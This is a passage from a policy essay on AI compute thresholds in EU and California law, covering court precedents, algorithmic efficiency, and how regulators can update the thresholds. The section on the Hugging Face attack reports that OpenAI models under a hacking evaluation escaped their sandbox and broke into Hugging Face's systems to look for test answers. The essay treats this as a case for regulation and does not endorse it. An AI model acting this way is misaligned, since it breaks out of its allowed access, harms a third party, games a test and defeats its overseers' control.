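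A federal law about "frontier models" with no number in it could lead to the same dispute. If an agency set the line at 10^26 operations and the best models used 50 times as much compute, a developer just above the line could argue that its model was far from the frontier. Congress can largely prevent this by explicitly telling the agency to set the amount of compute. But that instruction might not let the agency switch to a different measure, such as the results of capability tests.

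The law is less settled on how much authority Congress may delegate to an agency. A statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is so easy to meet that the Supreme Court has struck down only two laws for failing it, both in 1935. According to *Legal Considerations*, some commentators expect a stricter rule. Justice Gorsuch has argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details. On that view, a law that told an agency to define "frontier model" might have to state the definition's purpose, while a law that set the threshold at 10^26 would already have made the policy decision.

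### Alike, but legally different

EU courts use three related tests. Equal treatment means the law may treat comparable situations differently only with an objective justification. Proportionality means a measure must suit its aim and go no further than necessary. When a decision involves complex political or technical choices, judges intervene only if the legislature or the European Commission made a manifest error. The EU treaties also require laws to include a statement of reasons, though a general account of the aims is usually enough.

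The ruling closest to the argument from like cases is the European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008). The EU required steelworks to trade permits for their greenhouse gas emissions but left out the chemical and aluminium industries. Arcelor, a steel company, argued that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. The court agreed that the industries were comparable for this purpose but still upheld the law.

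According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the reasons, the industries differed substantially in their number of plants and direct emissions. The chemical industry had about 34,000 plants, and including them all would have made a new scheme much harder to run. Steelworks emitted about 175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 16 million for aluminium and similar metals. The court let the legislature begin with a limited scheme and extend it later, as long as it used objective criteria and the scientific data available at the time.

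In effect, the court accepted both premises of the argument about models A and B but rejected its conclusion. Administrative convenience can justify treating like cases differently, at least while a law is new. But the industries in this case differed greatly, while A and B differ by 2.4 percent, so the EU would have to defend the line by comparing the models above it with those below it as groups.

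### A presumption in court

The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 resembles one in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms. As Verfassungsblog (2024) explains, a company that meets certain numerical thresholds for three years counts as a "gatekeeper" unless it rebuts the presumption. The law presumes that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that businesses depend on it to reach customers, and that its position is entrenched.

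In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation before the EU General Court. Its worldwide market value was above the €75 billion threshold, but it argued that its European turnover was low. The Commission dismissed this as irrelevant because a company can qualify through either its market value or its turnover. According to LexBlog, the court disagreed and held that a company above the market value threshold may still use low turnover as evidence that it lacks a significant impact. ByteDance lost anyway because its evidence was too weak, and it then appealed to the Court of Justice.

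A company in this position has to "manifestly" call the presumption into question, as it would under the AI Act. If the courts apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, the Commission could not refuse to consider relevant evidence about model B just because B had exceeded 10^25 operations. But B's developer could not win merely by showing that B was only 0.8 percent over the threshold.

Comparisons with other companies may not help much either. Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* notes that a company relying on the Commission's treatment of another company has to explain why their situations are comparable. B's developer could do this easily if the Commission had exempted a nearly identical model above the threshold. Model A is a weaker comparison because the presumption never applied to it.

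### Forty-five million users

The EU legislature itself set the Digital Services Act's threshold for extra duties at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Zalando, a fashion retailer, and Amazon both challenged their designation under the Act, and the General Court dismissed both cases in 2025.

Zalando's case (T-348/23) was mainly about how to count users. The company sold its own goods and also let other sellers use its website, and only the second activity made it a platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from the value of sales that about 30 million should count, which would have put it below the threshold. But it could not identify which visitors had seen the other sellers' offers, so the court allowed the Commission to count everyone.

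A developer with poor records could face the same problem. Suppose its model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total, and the developer says that 3 × 10^24 of them went to failed experiments that don't count. If it can't show which operations those were, the Commission could cite Zalando's case to justify counting them all.

Amazon (T-367/23) attacked the threshold more directly, arguing that marketplaces don't create the risks to society that justify the extra duties. This is an objection to using user numbers as a measure of risk. The court found no manifest error in the legislature's view that a very large marketplace could expose many people to illegal products. It also rejected Amazon's claim of unequal treatment. Both companies said they would appeal.

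### What a challenge to 10^25 would need

The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, so EU courts give it the deference they give to legislators' choices. A developer normally can't challenge the Act directly. It would have to wait for the Commission to decide against it, for example by rejecting its rebuttal, and then contest that decision by arguing that the threshold is invalid.

A challenger would have to show that legislators were manifestly wrong to treat compute as a sign of high-impact capabilities, or that 10^25 was manifestly unsuitable as a starting point. Better evidence for 10^26, such as the recommendation by Erben and colleagues, would not be enough, because a court can accept that another number was better and still uphold this one. EU courts usually judge a law by what legislators could have known when they adopted it. The AI Act dates from 2024, so later models are poor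 evidence against the original choice. The developer's right to rebut the presumption also makes the threshold easier to defend as proportionate.

If the Commission used its power to change the figure, its choice would be somewhat more open to legal challenge. A challenger could argue that the Commission had exceeded the power legislators gave it or ignored evidence it was supposed to consider. But judges would still allow it considerable discretion on a technical question.

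The 10^23 threshold, which comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, has the least protection from legal challenge. A developer usually can't ask a court to cancel the guidelines, but it can challenge a decision that relies on them. The judges would then interpret "general-purpose AI model" for themselves and could find that a model above 10^23 is not one. The guidelines constrain the Commission more than they constrain developers, because EU courts expect the Commission to follow its published criteria or explain why it has not.

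## When does the objection succeed?

A court that upholds a compute threshold decides only that the legislature had the right to choose it. The threshold may still work badly. The boundary objection can't show that it does, because that objection applies to every line, but the placement and measure objections can if the facts support them. Critics have the best case when developers need less and less compute to reach the same capability, when ordinary models start to cross the threshold, when nobody can give a current reason for its level, or when no official has the power to change it.

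### When the same ability takes less compute

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took much less. The models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of AI. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a law relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

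McCandlish gave no total for any model, and outsiders can't check the claim. It also makes Anthropic look good, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But by making it, McCandlish told competitors something that AI companies normally keep secret.

The disclosure says only "most", so the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a forum discussion of it (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). He had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26, but now thought that several of them were below 10^26. The disclosed figure reportedly includes training after the initial run, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving that out.

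A fixed line can become outdated this way within a few years. Suppose that an ability would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023, and that better methods cut the compute it needs to a third every year. By 2026 it takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the European line as well as the American one. The rate is uncertain, though. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their margin of error ran from five months to fourteen, or from about fivefold a year to a little under twofold:

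| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |

At any of these rates, training a model with that ability takes far less than 10^26 operations by 2026. At the threefold rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of progress.

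DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, yet one proposed treaty's drafters counted it among the models near the state of the art in August 2025. If a fifth of the compute behind DeepSeek's R1 came after pre-training, R1's total was about 3.75 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half of the European threshold and about a 27th of the American one.

### Better training and longer answers

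Part of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies should use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before this later stage, to help them set common limits. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thought that it would make a poor limit on its own, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of his figures, with abilities scored on the version of Epoch's capabilities index that Anthropic uses internally:

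| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(These losses are on a different scale from the Chinchilla figures for models A and B.)

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. CSIS counted GPT-4.5, but not o3, among the three models above 10^26 FLOP. If those estimates are right, the American threshold covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, the stronger model.

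Pretraining loss differs from training compute, which includes reinforcement learning. But Heim and Koessler's case for compute depends on two claims, that more compute goes with lower loss and that lower loss goes with greater abilities. Kaplan's figures weaken the second claim.

Developers can also use more compute to produce each answer, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks, but the extra operations would not count towards the total under any of these laws.

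Sara Hooker anticipated much of this in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that legislators who relied on thresholds overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities appear at which scale.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives an economic reason to expect the problem. American law regulates banks according to the capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers try to reduce even without a law, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. As an example of what developers could achieve in one year, Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so the saving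 in compute may have been smaller or larger than that.

### What a line can still catch

Defenders can accept most of this and still want a threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, defends compute thresholds only for dangerous abilities that no model has yet. Until then, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so it made sense to look for new dangers in high-compute models first.

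Nesov's comments on Anthropic's disclosure offer some support for this. He reasoned that if Claude Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods had since made training three times as efficient, another developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. These figures are guesses, but they suggest how the American threshold could cover the first model with a new ability but miss other developers' models that reproduce it with less compute a year or two later.

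Whether that is good enough depends on the law's purpose. If a government wants early warning, testing the first model with a new ability may be enough. If it wants to keep criminals from getting help with a weapon, the cheaper models matter just as much, and a criminal would have good reason to prefer one that nobody had tested.

Transformer also suggests fixing the measure by counting reinforcement learning, and perhaps the computation used to produce each answer, or by covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. Counting reinforcement learning would change nothing in California because SB 53 already does so, and Anthropic's totals reportedly include it too. Lawmakers had already removed a clause covering equally capable models from SB 1047.

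Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem either if some developers are much more efficient than others. Suppose one developer still needs 10^26 operations for an ability that another reaches with 3.7 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 gives them different duties even though their models can do the same things. The argument from like cases is much stronger here than it was for models A and B, because these two models are 27 times apart in compute and a capability test would treat them alike. A compute threshold could treat them alike only if it were low enough to cover both, and then it would also cover less efficient developers' models with far weaker abilities.

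### The attack on Hugging Face

According to IT之家, McCandlish said relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

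KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different explanation for why OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. If this is right, a threshold of 10^25 would not have made the attack reportable, even if it had brought more of OpenAI's models under the law.

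The exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. A late version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, includes one type of reportable incident that requires no death or injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show deception and an increased catastrophic risk.

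The attack is therefore weak evidence against the threshold. A critic who blames a threshold for failing to cover an incident has to show that the rest of the law would have covered it.

California's own review focused on developers' duties. The state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November, after consulting outside experts and the emergency services office. CalMatters lists the main recommendations, which include reporting more kinds of incidents, cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, and requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Neither that list nor the one in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes a new compute threshold.

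The state would still have to decide who must comply. Newsom's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced systems. A statute covering all AI companies would require independent safety testing even for a two-person start-up. If the statute covered only major developers of advanced systems, legislators would have to define "major" and "advanced", and 10^26 would be the obvious threshold. The recommendations are not binding and would need legislation to take effect.

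### When ordinary models cross the line

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because computing gets cheaper every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. If the threshold were instead always a tenth of the largest training run so far, they expected it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

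Ball warned in 2024 that a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover much of the AI industry. That had not happened by May 2026, when CSIS could count only three models above it, although some developers may have kept larger training runs secret. Anthropic's disclosure is also a reason to doubt forecasts that a very large number of models will cross the threshold, since a leading company can apparently release many of its new models without reaching it.

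To prove that the line is too low, the critic has to show that most of the additional models are harmless and that the burden of regulating them outweighs the benefit. A long list of covered models isn't enough, because if all 300 could help someone build a biological weapon, the law should cover all 300.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, tried to make that case on 30 November 2026. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of the 10^27 associated with the leading models. He argued that it would impose costs on smaller companies and independent developers that rich laboratories could absorb more easily.

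He is right about how fixed costs work. Take the invented duty of $5 million and Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of what training costs:

| Training compute | Cost of the final run | A $5 million duty as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $7 million | 71% |
| 10^26 | $70 million | 7% |
| 10^27 | $700 million | 0.7% |

A duty that a leading laboratory would hardly notice could lead a smaller one not to train the model. The effect depends on the duty's cost, and a short transparency report would cost far less than $5 million.

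Whether the objection succeeds also depends on who has the duty. Anthropic has recommended a 10^25 threshold since June 2026, and according to McCandlish the proposal concerns models from large developers. If a statute limited the heavier duties to large developers, for example with a revenue test like the $500 million one in SB 53, the independent developers Sacks mentioned would escape them. On the day of Sacks's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he wanted it to cover only companies at or near the frontier and left the level of compute to a regulator.

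Sacks's comparison with 10^27 looks weaker after McCandlish's disclosure four days later. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, they exceeded a 10^25 threshold by less than a factor of ten, whereas Sacks's figure implies a factor of a hundred. At the threefold annual rate of progress, 10^25 operations in 2026 achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^26 would have in 2023. By that measure, the threshold Sacks considers too strict is looser than the one President Biden adopted.

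Sacks has also accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to protect itself from competitors. McCandlish answers this kind of charge by saying that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since its efficient training keeps many of its models between the two thresholds. This is plausible for large competitors whose models are above 10^26 anyway, but it doesn't apply to a small company that would be regulated for the first time, and Anthropic can afford the paperwork. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, doubts the accusation because he thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in public.

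This dispute arises partly because people want compute thresholds both to cover capable models and to spare small developers, and these aims conflict. Transformer recommends compute thresholds partly because compute and cost go together, so only developers who can afford testing have to do it. But three years after a $70 million training run of 10^26 operations, a developer would need only 3.7 × 10^24 operations to reach the same ability. If computing also kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the later run would cost just under $1 million. Legislators who lower the threshold to keep covering models of that ability will start to regulate small developers. If they leave it alone or raise it to spare those developers, they will exempt models that would have worried them three years earlier. A revenue test protects small developers by exempting their models, however capable.

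### When nobody can give a reason for the level

Both thresholds were originally chosen for a reason. In December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the European Commission explained that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Nobody understood the abilities of such models well enough, so it seemed reasonable to place more obligations on their developers. President Biden's order, issued less than two months earlier, was meant to cover only the generation after those models, so its threshold was ten times higher.

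The reasons for the thresholds supported a range of values. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a European threshold of 1.5 × 10^25 would also have covered it. The drafters chose round numbers, as legislators usually do.

The American number then spread from an order that mainly required reports to laws with other purposes, such as requiring yearly outside audits in Illinois. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists it as one way to identify large AI companies, alongside a valuation above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI.

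Copying a threshold helps companies that operate in several states, because they have only one number to plan around. But a legislature that copied the number in 2025 or 2026 needed a reason for it that did not depend on the models of 2023.

One such reason, that 10^26 spares developers who can't afford a very large training run, still holds. The other, that it separates the most capable models from the rest, is doubtful if McCandlish is right. The placement objection therefore succeeds against 10^26 as a way to find the most capable models, but not as a way to find the most expensive training runs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the targets of SB 53 as the developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". Legislators could treat those as the same models in 2023, but they can no longer safely do so.

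An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered some models below the compute threshold. According to the committee, legislators removed those models from the bill to satisfy opponents. The need to get the bill passed explains why 10^26 became a strict condition in California, but it gives no reason to think the excluded models are safe.

The European threshold of 10^25, by contrast, covers models that only match GPT-4 and are no longer among the most advanced, so Erben and colleagues had a good reason to recommend raising it to 10^26. But it probably also covers many of the efficient Claude models that the American threshold misses. Raising it would exempt some of the best new models along with the obsolete ones. The European Commission could partly address this by designating those new models individually.

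### When nobody can move the line

An outdated number does less harm if someone can replace it quickly. The laws and bills differ greatly in this respect:

| Law or proposal | Who can change the compute figure | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | The figure, up or down; it can also add benchmarks |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | The figure, up or down, but not the measure |
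| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Anything, by passing a new statute |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A Commerce Department official | The figure, apparently only upwards |
| California ballot measure (proposed) | A commission | The figure |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. At the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 24 percent in three months and 42 percent in six. The law therefore lets the Commission keep up, but by December 2026 it had left the figure at 10^25, so critics can fairly ask whether it will use the power.

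California's process is slower. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. A new threshold on the same schedule would apply from January 2028, a year after the recommendation. At the threefold rate, a figure that was right when recommended would be three times too high by then.

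California's SB 1047 would have been easier to update. It would have kept the old definition in force until a state agency set new compute levels, so a delay would not have left the law without a definition. Legislators removed a similar power for the Attorney General from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The opponents reasonably argued that an official who can lower a threshold can impose duties on companies that the legislature meant to leave alone, perhaps for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act avoids this danger by letting the official only raise the thresholds. But if better algorithms are the main problem, the threshold needs to come down, and the official could not lower it. Alternatively, a law could let an agency move the threshold both ways within limits, say between 10^24 and 10^27, and only for training runs that start after the change.

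### Waiting for evidence

Defenders often answer complaints about a threshold's level by saying that regulators will learn. In Transformer's version of this answer, regulators raise the threshold if tests of the models above it find nothing dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They say policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and expose the public to serious risks if they wait.

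As with the fifteen clean inspections in the earlier example, a few uneventful years don't justify raising the threshold tenfold. To rule out a 1 percent chance of danger per model at 95 percent confidence, regulators would need about 300 clean results from tests that never missed a dangerous model. CSIS counted only about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP.

Lowering the threshold is harder still, because the law collects little evidence about the models below it. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, California encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. If such a model does something alarming, the state may hear of it only from the press or the victim. Regulators can therefore discover that a threshold is too low by testing the models it covers and finding them harmless, but they have no comparable way to discover that it is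 too high.

Anthropic disclosed its totals voluntarily. A legislature could check whether its threshold still works by requiring large developers to report the approximate training compute of every model they release, and by funding tests on a small sample of models below the threshold.
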